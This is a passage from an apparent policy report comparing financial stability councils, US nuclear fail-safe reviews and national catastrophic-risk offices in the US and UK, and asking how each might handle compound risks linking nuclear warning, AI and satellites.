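The other three designations ended without a court ruling. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the firm had sold most of its lending businesses. In the U.S. Treasury announcement, Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, called designation "a two-way process". GE Capital is the best evidence that the threat of stricter supervision can persuade a firm to become less dangerous, though its parent also had commercial reasons to shrink it. The council released AIG in September 2017, when it had about half the assets it held before the crisis. In January 2018 the government dropped its appeal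 in the MetLife case. The council released Prudential, the last firm on the list, that October, although it had grown since 2013. By then the council had different members under a different president, and the Congressional Research Service warns that new members may reverse a designation for reasons unrelated to any change at the firm.

### The American council in 2026

The council has not designated another company since MetLife. It made designation harder in 2019 and easier in 2023, and on 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose making it harder again, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2026), the council would first look for risky activities across the whole market and ask the existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider a single company only if that failed, and only if the company could do "severe" damage to the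 economy. It could also write to a regulator about a risk and ask for a written plan by a set date, much like the European method.

The proposal would bring back a cost-benefit test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion and that designating the company for stricter supervision would cut the chance of collapse by a fifth. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, designation is worth $1 billion a year (0.2 × 0.01 × $500 billion). If it is 0.1 per cent, designation is worth $100 million a year. A cost of $300 million a year would be justified only in the first case. Nobody can measure a giant insurer's failure rate precisely enough to know which case applies. The council accepts that such failures are unpredictable, and would not require proof that distress was likely.

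Supporters of the change argue that existing regulators know their industries best, and that singling out one company distorts competition. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written jointly with two other campaign groups, objects that the proposal would make dangerous firms harder to designate, which it clearly would. Whether that matters depends on whether regulators act when the council asks them to, and a single formal recommendation in 15 years is little evidence of whether they do.

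The proposal also describes the sources of danger broadly enough that they could include deliberate acts by states or other groups, and the law already requires the council to watch for risks from outside finance. At the July meeting, members heard a briefing on a geopolitical risk exercise and a presentation by Treasury staff on the council's AI working group, and they were still working on the final guidance, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September they heard that the financial system "remains resilient" and approved a budget of $9.3 million for the coming year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which has no announcement about the guidance. The research office that gathers the council's data is much bigger, with 162 staff in 2024, but it was due to shrink in 2026 to its smallest size since its early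 years. It has had no permanent director since 2022.

### The pension-fund crisis of September 2022

British pension schemes have to pay pensions decades from now. When interest rates fall, they need more money today to cover those payments, so many hold government bonds (gilts), whose prices rise as rates fall. Schemes that could not afford enough gilts put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed to buy more.

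A simplified example shows the weakness. A liability-driven investment (LDI) fund has £100 million of capital from pension schemes and £200 million of debt, and owns £300 million of long-term gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts lose about a fifth of their value, or £60 million. The fund now has £240 million of gilts and only £40 million of capital, so its holdings have risen from three times its capital to six times. To get back to three, it must collect £40 million from the schemes or sell £120 million of gilts. If many funds sell, the price falls further and they all have to raise more money or sell more gilts.

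On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Interest rates on 30-year gilts rose from below 4 per cent to about 5 per cent within days. The Bank of England calculated that liability-driven investment (LDI) funds might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts quickly, in a market that usually traded about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion a day until 14 October, or £65 billion in all. It bought £19.3 billion and had sold all of it by January, at a profit of about £3.8 billion. Researchers at the Bank later attributed at least half of the fall in gilt prices to forced selling, which resulted from the way the funds were structured.

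Most of the pension schemes were short of cash rather than insolvent. Higher interest rates had made their future pensions cheaper to provide, so on the usual measure many were healthier than before. But the trustees of small schemes could not always send cash to the funds in time. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, and the Financial Conduct Authority oversaw the managers who ran the funds. Most of the funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg and regulated there, while the Bank of England supervised many of the banks that lent to them.

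In 2018 the FPC examined how pension funds and other investors would find cash if interest rates jumped by one percentage point. It concluded that most could cope, though it wanted better data. It could only recommend action, because it had no power to direct the Pensions Regulator or anyone in Dublin or Luxembourg. Federal officials had been in a similar position over the gas wells in Texas, but the FPC had also underestimated the shock, as the actual rise in rates was larger and faster than the one it had examined.

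The repair was quicker than in Texas. In March 2023 the FPC recommended that LDI funds be able to survive a rise in gilt yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, and in April 2024 the Irish and Luxembourg regulators required funds in their countries to withstand 3 points. Yields on 30-year gilts have since passed their 2022 peak without another crisis, but they rose over months, which gave the funds time to raise cash. A House of Lords committee wanted the FPC to have the power to direct pension regulators too.

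The ESRB adopted its first general warning about the European financial system on 22 September 2022, the day before the tax cuts. It published the warning a week later, when the Bank of England was already buying gilts. The ESRB's members had seen that markets were fragile, but their warning was too broad to give pension trustees a reason to find more cash.

### Whether anyone has shown that councils work

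CIGFO, a council of American inspectors general, set out to evaluate FSOC's designation process in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), which covers December 2019 to July 2024. The committee responsible for designations was supposed to meet every quarter but never met during that period. FSOC explained that there had been no company to consider, and that two other committees, which met regularly, were looking for threats. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the committee's charter to match. They gave no opinion on whether the process was adequate, because the March proposal would soon replace it.

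That result is odd for a review that began in March 2024. The auditors reported that member agencies considered the process workable, but the review was examining those same agencies' cooperation. The committee's inactivity could equally reflect a calm market or a council that had lost interest in designating anyone.

The economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang studied financial stability committees in dozens of countries and found that those with stronger powers and fewer member agencies were more likely to make banks build up the extra capital buffer. This gives some support to the British design over the American one. But the committees' design may not be the cause, since a government that worries about financial crises may both create a strong committee and demand more capital. The comparison also measures whether the committees acted, not whether they prevented crises, and there have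 been too few large crises since 2010 to test that directly.

### What nuclear, AI and space bodies lack

Even with these weaknesses, the councils had three advantages that a similar body for nuclear command, AI and space would lack.

Financial stability councils can draw on shared data. Banks and insurers publish accounts, and regulators collect far more in confidence, which the law requires them to share with the council. When the UK's Financial Policy Committee found that it knew too little about pension schemes, it could ask for a survey. By contrast, nuclear warning procedures are secret even from most of the government, satellite companies guard their outage records, and AI developers may not know which command post uses their model. A council covering these fields could give a few of its members security clearance, but outsiders would find it hard to check their conclusions in the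 way a judge checked those of the US Financial Stability Oversight Council.

Finance also has frequent small crises to learn from. Money market funds ran into trouble in 2008 and again in 2020, when the second crisis exposed a mistake in the reforms made after the first. A two-week crisis in 2022 led to a new standard for liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. The dozens of alarm conferences a year at NORAD around 1980 suggest that nuclear forces have small failures to learn from too, but the public figures stop in 1983. AI systems and satellites fail often, and more publicly, but those incidents seldom involve nuclear warning. They therefore give little practice with the most important case, in which an AI or satellite failure affects nuclear warning.

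The third advantage is an agreed measure of loss. Collyer could tell FSOC to weigh costs against benefits because both can be measured in dollars, however uncertain the probabilities. In the constructed satellite case, the operator counted minutes of lost service, the AI evaluator counted wrong answers, and the nuclear staff feared both a false alarm and a missed attack. These losses have no common unit. A council deciding whether to delay a satellite update would have to compare a small rise in one kind of nuclear danger with a small fall in another.

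The Bank of England could also create money and buy gilts within hours of deciding to, a remedy that no council provides. Its purchases gave the pension schemes more than two weeks to raise cash. Nuclear commanders have no way to gain that much time once an alarm has sounded. The closest equivalent is to arrange for more time beforehand, for instance by keeping missile submarines far from the other side's coast.

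## Independent fail-safe reviews of nuclear weapons systems

A council like those that monitor the financial system could learn little about nuclear warning unless its members could see secret procedures. The United States has twice opened such procedures to people from outside its nuclear forces, both times for a fail-safe review. This is an independent search of nuclear weapons and related systems for ways they could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation.

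In engineering, a fail-safe device is one that does no harm when it breaks. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, quotes a US Air Force memorandum that applied the idea to bombers in 1958. The bombers could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a specific order, so a broken radio would end the mission instead of starting a war.

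### What reviewers look at

The government that owns the weapons commissions the review and decides who sees the result. Reviewers need security clearances because they study weapon designs, launch procedures and how officers judge a warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has campaigned for these reviews since 2020. Its *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives three examples of the safeguards involved: locks that block a weapon until someone enters a code, switches that prevent a detonation if other protections fail, and a requirement that no one be able to launch or detonate a weapon alone.

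Reviewers also have to compare the rules with what people actually do, because reading the rules alone would not have revealed either of two American errors. In 2006 the military sent Taiwan four electrical fuses for intercontinental missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. Zhu (2024), in *Nuclear Fail-Safe*, blames many nuclear accidents on several people in a row taking shortcuts, as happened in 2007 when a B-52 carried six nuclear missiles across the United States.

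The review produces a mostly classified report to the defence secretary and a closed briefing for Congress. Reviewers can recommend changes but cannot order them.

### The Kirkpatrick commission

Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, set up the first review at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it from 1990 to 1992. The government has released only a redacted version of the final report. According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the commission had three working groups, on security, technology and risk reduction, and drew on five study groups. To stay independent, it took briefings from experts outside government, used red teams and considered dissent from the study groups' results.

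Cheney asked the commission whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a valid order promptly. Submarines show how these aims conflict. At the time, the officers of an American missile submarine, acting together, could physically fire its missiles without a code from shore. A coded lock would stop a rogue crew, but it could also stop a loyal one if an attack had cut off the message containing the code. The commission examined such locks for all nuclear weapons at sea. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon added them to its ballistic missile submarines, and dates the end of that work to 1996 or 1997.

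The commission also studied devices that would destroy a missile or bomb after launch. A president could use these to stop a mistaken strike, but an enemy who learned the signal could use it to stop a deliberate one. A study group compared five versions. Very little is public about what the commission recommended or what the Pentagon then did.

Other unclassified proposals included stricter personnel standards, agreements to consult other countries after a nuclear incident, and a common US-Russian vocabulary for command and control. The censors removed everything about China.

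Steven Andreasen, who worked on defence policy at the National Security Council in the 1990s, credits the commission with "more than 50 steps" against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use (Andreasen (2024), in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). Outsiders can trace very few of them. Apart from the submarine locks, NTI found only one public statement, which said that the Pentagon had clarified procedures for the messages that carry launch orders. At least four of the commission's risk-reduction ideas also appear in a Pentagon paper from November 1991, but the commission was still working then, so either group could have influenced the other. Andreasen's number may well be right, since much of the report is secret, but nobody without a clearance can check it.

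### The review completed in 2024

In March 2020 Nunn proposed that every nuclear-armed state review its own systems, according to *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a page from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network. Congress ordered a second American review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2022 and told the defence secretary to conduct it "in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's. Congress's stated reason was new threats from cyber, space and information warfare.

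The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review described the fail-safe review as covering nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the systems that detect and assess attacks. NTI's *Failsafe Review*, a fact sheet from October 2022, asked for substantial input from private companies and scientists, and for Congress to follow up on the results.

The reviewers finished in 2024, shortly before President Trump returned to office, and covered "all U.S. nuclear systems", according to NTI. Their findings remain secret, and accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not yet been, whereas NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that it had. NTI is more likely to know, because it worked with Congress on the law. Berghofer also reported that the Trump administration had said nothing publicly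 about the review or about acting on it.

Almost all public information about the two reviews comes from advocates of further reviews. NTI lobbied for the second review, and the European Leadership Network, its partner in the campaign, receives money from the same foundation. Both organizations acknowledge that they can confirm little about the reviews.

### NTI's proposal for AI

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for new reviews that take AI into account. It argued that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test new technology.

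The assumption about testing is the most doubtful, because nobody can write a full specification for a large AI model. The false report about a Chinese ship casts doubt on the assumption about human judgement, because people stayed in control throughout and still acted on an AI system's mistake.

The assumption about design was weak protection even before AI, because a system can work as designed and still be wrong, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. AI makes this problem harder to manage because engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer.

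NTI wants reviewers to look beyond command and control to AI in intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, and in the wider flow of information to leaders. Governments would first have to find out where they are using AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) more modestly recommended that oversight and reviews of the American arsenal take AI into account.

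NTI's broad scope fits the way AI is spreading, but almost any information could influence a president in a crisis, and a review that tried to cover all of it could not be finished. A workable review could start from a few critical moments, such as the conference where officials judge a warning, and trace the information used in them back to its sources. Reviewers could stop tracing wherever an independent check would catch an error in time.

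### Satellites, suppliers and AI companies

Satellites fall within the scope of the second review. Missile-warning satellites are part of the systems that detect and assess an attack, and Breaking Defense includes the Advanced Extremely High Frequency communications satellites among some 62 systems that carry nuclear command equipment. In The National Interest's *Nuclear Weapons Must Be Safe from Cyber Threats*, Erin Dumbacher, then at NTI, suggested that the reviewers also ask whether nuclear and conventional systems, including warning systems in space, could be isolated from each other to reduce entanglement. It is secret whether the reviewers considered this question.

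Fail-safe reviews partly cover commercial suppliers, because engineers can test the components that go into a nuclear system. Dumbacher describes a national laboratory that used $5 commercial capacitors to save money on a warhead programme. Tests showed that they fell short of nuclear standards, and replacing them and redesigning the system cost taxpayers millions. But a satellite operator may also affect nuclear warning by updating its satellites' software, even if it sells no parts to the nuclear forces. Commercial technology is also becoming more common in the arsenal. Dumbacher counted at least 46 nuclear modernisation programmes, and NTI estimated that nine in ten would add or upgrade digital components.

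AI companies are the least certain case. Reviewers in 2024 could have examined any AI inside a nuclear system, but the chatbot behind the report on the Chinese ship was used for ordinary intelligence work. NTI's proposal would bring intelligence uses like this into a review. To assess them properly, reviewers would also need the developer's test results and a record of each change to the model. A defence secretary can order a military command to hand over its files, but would need a contract or a law to get files from a company.

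In the hypothetical satellite case, fail-safe reviewers could have seen the nuclear staff's rule for counting alarms, which outside engineers could not see. To find the shared fault, they would still have needed records from the satellite operator and the AI evaluator. A fail-safe review could therefore close much of the gap between the three domains, but only if the government had secured access to those records in advance.

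### Secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep the findings of these reviews secret. A list of weaknesses in a nuclear command system would help an attacker, especially before engineers had fixed them. Publishing it could also make an enemy doubt that the country could retaliate, which would weaken deterrence.

Someone who needs a finding may lack the clearance to see it. If reviewers discovered the flaw in the constructed case, the satellite operator would have to change how it installs updates but might never hear of the problem. Officials could tell the operator, for example, to wait for the warning centre's acknowledgement before each update, without revealing the classified reason. Dumbacher proposed publishing a summary of the unclassified findings and circulating the full version to all the relevant departments, including Energy, which builds the warheads.

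Some reviews of nuclear forces have been fairly open. In 2014, after a cheating scandal among missile officers, an Independent Review Team visited six Navy and seven Air Force nuclear sites to look for problems of leadership, investment and morale, and the Pentagon published the team's report. Leadership, investment and morale are easier to discuss in public than the rules for judging a missile warning, so the precedent applies to only part of a fail-safe review.

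### Who the reviewers are

Most people who understand nuclear operations and hold the necessary clearances have worked in the field. Reviewers with that background know where to look and are hard to mislead, but they may share their former colleagues' assumptions about satellites or software, and compound threats often depend on such assumptions. The 2014 review was severe even though a retired general who had once run Strategic Air Command co-led it. Berghofer calls the reviewers in both American fail-safe reviews semi-independent because they had access to secrets but did not belong to the nuclear enterprise.

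Briefings from outside experts, which Kirkpatrick's commission used, are only a partial answer. A satellite engineer can describe how satellites fail but must see a warning centre's procedures to know which failures matter to it. Giving a few satellite engineers and AI evaluators temporary clearances would be slower, but they could ask their own questions. They would also need to see raw records. Otherwise they would depend on the people under review for data, as NASA's safety reviewers did before the *Challenger* launch.

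### Intervals and the duty to act

The second review ended 32 years after the first. A company that updated an AI tool every two months would release about 190 versions in that time. Even if reviews took place every five years, the company would release 30 versions between them.

American officials assess their own systems more often. U.S. Code's *Chapter 24* requires an assessment of the safety, security and reliability of delivery systems and nuclear command in every even-numbered year. C4ISRNET's *Harden the cybersecurity of US nuclear complex now* adds that a law for fiscal 2021 requires periodic reviews of cyber vulnerabilities. These assessments can catch known kinds of problems early, but they are less likely to question basic assumptions because the officials responsible for a system are judging their own work.

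Andreasen wants the president to make independent reviews a regular process. For AI, tests triggered by changes to a model might be more useful than reviews on a fixed timetable. Reviewers could list the models that inform nuclear decisions and require new tests whenever a developer significantly alters one, much as a change to critical nuclear software can reopen its certification.

The Pentagon does not have to adopt the reviewers' recommendations, and it is sometimes right not to. For example, it may have had sound technical reasons for not putting destruct devices on its missiles, if that is what it decided. Congress could still follow the model of the European Systemic Risk Board and require the defence secretary either to act on each recommendation or to explain to Congress, in a classified letter if necessary, why the Pentagon rejected it.

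### Responses from other nuclear-armed states

NTI wants all nine nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews. They could start without a treaty, since each would examine only its own weapons. According to Berghofer, the United States is the only one known to have carried out a review so far.

Britain has not committed to an independent fail-safe review. In the House of Lords on 6 March 2023, Des Browne, a former defence secretary who supports the NTI campaign, asked whether the government would follow the American example. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records that the defence minister, Baroness Goldie, expressed "absolute confidence" in the British deterrent and declined to give details of how the government checks it. Another former defence secretary, Lord Reid, asked whether complex, increasingly autonomous systems were eroding people's ability to override them. Goldie promised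 that political leaders would keep control of the weapons however the government used AI. That only partly answers Reid, because the promise, like those of other governments, covers the decision to use the weapons but not the advice behind it. A secretive official group appears to audit the British deterrent for vulnerabilities, so Britain may already do some of this work under another name.

France avoids the term "fail-safe" and considers its own arrangements unique. Its public defence code describes a system of government control that separates responsibility for securing the weapons from responsibility for carrying out orders. The government reports to parliament on this system and updated it in 2024 to deal with new threats to information systems. Berghofer cites France as proof that a government can explain its safeguards without giving away secrets. Readers cannot tell from the published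 rules whether anyone independent tests those safeguards.

Zhu Junwei of the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, supports regular internal reviews, citing military AI and the vulnerability of satellites. Zhu writes that China would welcome American experience and might offer its own views in return if it did not feel under pressure. This is a scholar's opinion, not official policy. Chinese and Russian lack an easy equivalent for "fail-safe", and Berghofer suggests that the five main nuclear powers begin with a glossary.

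NTI and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, but attending does not commit a government to anything. Russia, Israel and North Korea are not among these countries, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, signed a 2023 statement supporting such reviews.

States could share their review methods but keep their results private. One government might suggest that others privately check whether their warning rules ever count two alarms as separate evidence when a single fault could cause both. NTI lists a self-assessment framework of this general kind, which the European Leadership Network published in 2024 for governments introducing new technology into nuclear command. Rivals could not verify that such a check had taken place, so it would do little to build trust. It could still prevent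 a war, because if Russia fixed a faulty warning rule, the fix would protect Americans even if they never heard about it.

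## National offices for catastrophic risk

A fail-safe review starts with nuclear weapons and works outward to whatever affects them. The United States and Britain have also tried to survey every major hazard from one place in government. Congress ordered its first such assessment in 2022, and British officials have compiled a national list of risks since 2005. The United States had earlier gone further by putting 22 agencies under one Department of Homeland Security, which had to respond to Hurricane Katrina two years later.

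### The American act of 2022

In June 2022 Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a committee on global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have required the president to assess this risk with the committee's support. A presidential representative would have co-chaired the committee with an official from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters.

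The version Congress passed that December gives the work to the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA instead of a committee, and they must coordinate with officials from a long list of agencies. The list, now in the U.S. Code, includes the heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so warhead safety and AI testing are both represented. It doesn't name Strategic Command or Space Command, although the defence secretary could send someone from either. Congress also dropped the director of national intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve, who were in the original bill.

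The act required a report by December 2023 and requires another every ten years. Each report must estimate the total risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years, assess the most worrying threats separately, and list all potential threats, "even those that may have very low likelihood".

The act also requires a plan for looking after the population in a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed together, that state governments are largely out of action, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. This may be the most useful part of the law for compound threats, because a plan designed for several simultaneous failures can work even if nobody foresaw the cause. FEMA must test the plan in an exercise within a year of adopting it, and Congress must receive a report within a year of the exercise. But the act sets no deadline for adopting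 the plan, so the later deadlines may never take effect. The act also gives the secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security gave the first assessment to a research centre that RAND runs for it. RAND had done similar work for the department, which asked it in 2016 to compare natural and man-made hazards so that officials could set priorities (RAND, 2018). According to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, the new assessment came out around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline.

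In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they describe how it could cause a catastrophe and consider four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of basic human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They also judge how good the evidence is, how the risk may change over ten years and what could reduce it. They find that the risk is rising for nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and AI, though they are very unsure how fast the AI risk is changing.

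The summary of findings contains no estimate of the total risk, although the act calls for one. A total based on the summary's numbers would mean little, because it would depend almost entirely on which estimate of nuclear war the analyst chose, and not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. A supervolcanic eruption of the largest class happens about once in 15,000 years, which is a chance of about 0.2 per cent in 30 years. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent. At a steady yearly rate, 80 per cent a century is about 38 per cent in 30 years (1 − 0.2^0.3 ≈ 0.38).

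Willis and colleagues think interactions between hazards are one of the four factors that will drive future risk, but they discuss these interactions directly on only about a page. That page mentions about nine of the 15 possible pairs among the six hazards, mostly in a sentence each. For example, a pandemic could make war more likely, and a very large asteroid impact could set off a supervolcano. The rest of the analysis concentrates on each hazard's direct effects, because the researchers had low confidence in existing knowledge of indirect effects.

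The chapter on AI is an exception because it treats AI mainly as something that worsens other dangers. Willis and colleagues consider an AI system that launches weapons by itself the least likely route from AI to nuclear war. They think it much more likely that a decision-support system would wrongly report an attack and a leader would retaliate. This scenario is similar to the constructed satellite case but doesn't involve satellites. The assessment has no chapter on space security, and the only hazards from space it covers are asteroids and comets.

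Reviewing six hazards in one volume was still worthwhile because it showed how much the strength of the evidence varies between them, and it let the researchers recommend measures, such as stockpiles and evacuation plans, that would help in several kinds of disaster. But the AI chapter describes the technology as it was in 2024, and the law does not require another report until December 2033.

### American policy since the assessment

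In March 2025, President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (White House, 2025) told officials to publish a resilience strategy within 90 days and develop a National Risk Register within 240 days, or by mid-November 2025. The register is supposed to quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure and inform federal budgets. That could give it more influence than the RAND assessment, which nobody in government has to use.

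The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) appeared in June, about a year late, and describes the register as still to come. It criticises existing policies for managing "isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption", a complaint that students of compound threats would share. But it also calls for quantifying risk from realistic assessments instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Some such filter is necessary, since people can invent frightening combinations faster than officials can study them. However, a compound threat usually looks speculative to each agency that sees only part of it, so an official using this filter might have discarded the idea of a bomber crashing beside the radar at Thule.

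The strategy does not mention the 2022 act. There is no public sign that FEMA has adopted the catastrophe plan or held the exercise, though information about either could be restricted. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FEMA had only partially followed leading practices for risk assessment and information quality in its tool for comparing natural hazards.

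### The British risk assessment

British officials maintain a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a shorter National Risk Register. For each risk, a department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that experts consider plausible enough to plan for. Officials score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and place it on a grid. The 2023 register, which had 89 risks, gives the likelihood over two years for malicious acts and over five years for everything else. A likelihood score of 1 means below 0.2 per cent, and a score of 3 means from 1 to 5 per cent. The impact score covers deaths, economic cost, loss of essential services and several other kinds of harm.

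The grid lets ministers compare a flood with a cyberattack, and each risk has a department that must prepare for it. But the scores do not show how two risks are connected. Suppose, with invented figures, that a severe cold spell and a national gas shortage each have a 4 per cent chance of happening in five years. If they are unrelated, the chance of having both is 0.16 per cent, in the lowest band. If the cold makes a gas shortage 50 per cent likely, that chance rises to 2 per cent, in the middle band. Each risk would score the same in both cases, and the combination would not appear on the grid.

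Some departments write knock-on effects into their own scenarios. The scenario for a national power cut, for example, includes the loss of water, fuel and telephone services. This works when one event clearly causes the rest, but less well when two moderate events cause harm together, because neither department has a reason to write the combined scenario. Officials could not examine every combination, since 89 risks make 3,916 pairs and 113,564 groups of three. They would have to look for features that many risks share, such as a dependence on satellite timing.

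The 2023 register's format separates the three domains. It has one entry for deliberate disruption of space systems and another for nuclear miscalculation between other countries. It treats AI as a "chronic" risk, which officials assess separately from sudden emergencies. The register therefore covers each part of a scenario in which a satellite outage misleads an AI tool that supports nuclear warning, but it lists no department as responsible for the combination.

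### What the Lords and the Covid-19 Inquiry found

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a December 2021 report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, criticised the UK's system as too secretive and too focused on the short term. The committee also thought the system neglected unlikely but devastating events and the way one failure can lead to others. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer, whose whole job would be to challenge departments about risks they had missed.

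The Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined a much worse failure. The two relevant scenarios in the 2017 public register were an influenza pandemic that could kill up to 750,000 people and a new infectious disease that might kill up to 100. Covid-19 was a new disease that became a pandemic, and more than 230,000 people in the United Kingdom died with it. Planners had prepared mainly for influenza, and for coping with deaths rather than preventing infections, so they had given little thought to mass testing or the effects of a lockdown.

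Hallett's first report, in July 2024, called the emergency planning system "labyrinthine". It found that officials had relied too much on single scenarios and paid too little attention to how risks connect and build on one another. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios for each risk, no longer putting one department in charge of an emergency that affects the whole country, and creating an independent statutory body to advise on and check preparedness.

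The Inquiry's evidence supports the criticism of single scenarios better than the idea that a better list would have prevented the disaster. The register had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks for years. A large exercise in 2016 had produced 22 recommendations, and officials had completed only eight by June 2020. Some staff who might have worked on the rest were moved to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. As in Texas, officials knew about much of the problem and had not fixed it.

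Britain's experience also shows that a central risk assessment can become a source of common-cause failure. The devolved governments and local planners based their own assessments on the national one, so a single badly chosen scenario misled them all.

### The British changes

In December 2022 the UK government announced a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and an annual statement to Parliament, but it did not create a chief risk officer. The 2023 National Risk Register disclosed much more than earlier ones and described variations on many of its scenarios.

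After the Inquiry's report, officials began reassessing individual risks as evidence changed instead of reviewing the whole list every two years. In January 2025 the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should take charge of the largest emergencies, though it kept lead departments for the others. It published an analysis of chronic risks that July and ran a national pandemic exercise in the autumn. By the middle of 2025 it had not committed to the independent body.

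These changes address several specific criticisms, and a range of scenarios would have made it harder to overlook a disease like Covid-19. They do less to address combinations of risks, because departments still own individual risks, and risks are still scored separately on the grid.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress decided that too many agencies shared responsibility for domestic security. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003 with about 180,000 employees and took in FEMA, which had been independent since 1979. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), the law that created the department narrowed FEMA's mission and transferred many of its functions to the secretary of homeland security.

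Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005. Flood walls failed, most of New Orleans flooded and tens of thousands of people waited for days without enough food or water. The National Hurricane Center now puts the deaths at about 1,400, while older counts are above 1,800. Michael Chertoff, the homeland security secretary, did not declare an "incident of national significance" until the day after landfall. A House committee thought he should have done so two days before landfall. The government's plan for such disasters included a catastrophe annex, which would have sent help without waiting for states to ask, but he never activated it.

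Congressional investigators traced part of the failure to the merger. Responsibility for preparing states for disasters had moved to another part of the department, which weakened FEMA's relationships with local emergency managers. Experienced staff had left. The department focused on terrorism, and 12 of its 15 national planning scenarios were attacks. The merger also added a layer of management, which FEMA's director, Michael Brown, tried to avoid by calling the White House directly. He later testified that calling Secretary Chertoff would have wasted time. Brown had a reputation to defend, but if his account is right, Chertoff was supposed to have the full picture and lacked information that the White House had.

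The merger was not the main cause of the disaster. The flood walls were badly designed, the city ordered evacuation late, and a Senate committee concluded that FEMA had never been ready for a catastrophe on this scale. FEMA had also responded poorly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent. The Coast Guard, which joined Homeland Security with FEMA in 2003, rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina. But the department's founding law required the Coast Guard to remain a distinct organisation with its missions intact, and gave FEMA no such protection.

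The Senate committee wanted to replace FEMA with a stronger agency inside the Department of Homeland Security. Congress instead kept FEMA in the department and gave it protection like the Coast Guard's in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. The act returned most preparedness work to FEMA, required its head to have emergency management experience, and let that person advise the president directly. These changes helped, but GAO reports that nearly 20 years later governments at every level still struggle with large disasters.

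A bill to make FEMA independent again passed a House committee 57 to 3 in September 2025. Supporters argue that independence would create clear lines of authority and stop disaster relief from being confused with national security. Opponents reply that another reorganisation would use up resources without fixing the worst problems. Davidson (2026) reported in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* that the bill had not reached a vote of the full House by July 2026. Representative Delia Ramirez would go further and split Homeland Security into standalone agencies, according to *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

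The administration once promised to abolish FEMA in its existing form. In May 2026 its review council instead proposed a smaller role for the agency, according to PBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA review board reveals recommendations for changing the agency* (2026). The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the council also recommended cutting staff and raising the cost at which a disaster qualifies for some federal aid. FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told a House panel on 19 November that major changes were coming but gave no details, according to News From The States' *FEMA chief, US House members push for emergency management changes* (2026). FEMA is supposed to help assess global catastrophes, but its future size and duties remain uncertain.

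### The case for separate domains

The response to Hurricane Katrina suggests that merging nuclear, AI and space safety could erode specialist expertise. Specialists learn from long practice and from colleagues who understand their mistakes. In a merged department, they compete for money with whatever danger worries the leadership most, as disaster planners competed with counterterrorism after 2001. An agency can also take on too many tasks without a merger. NIAC (2024), an advisory council on infrastructure, concluded in a draft report that this had happened to FEMA as disasters increased.

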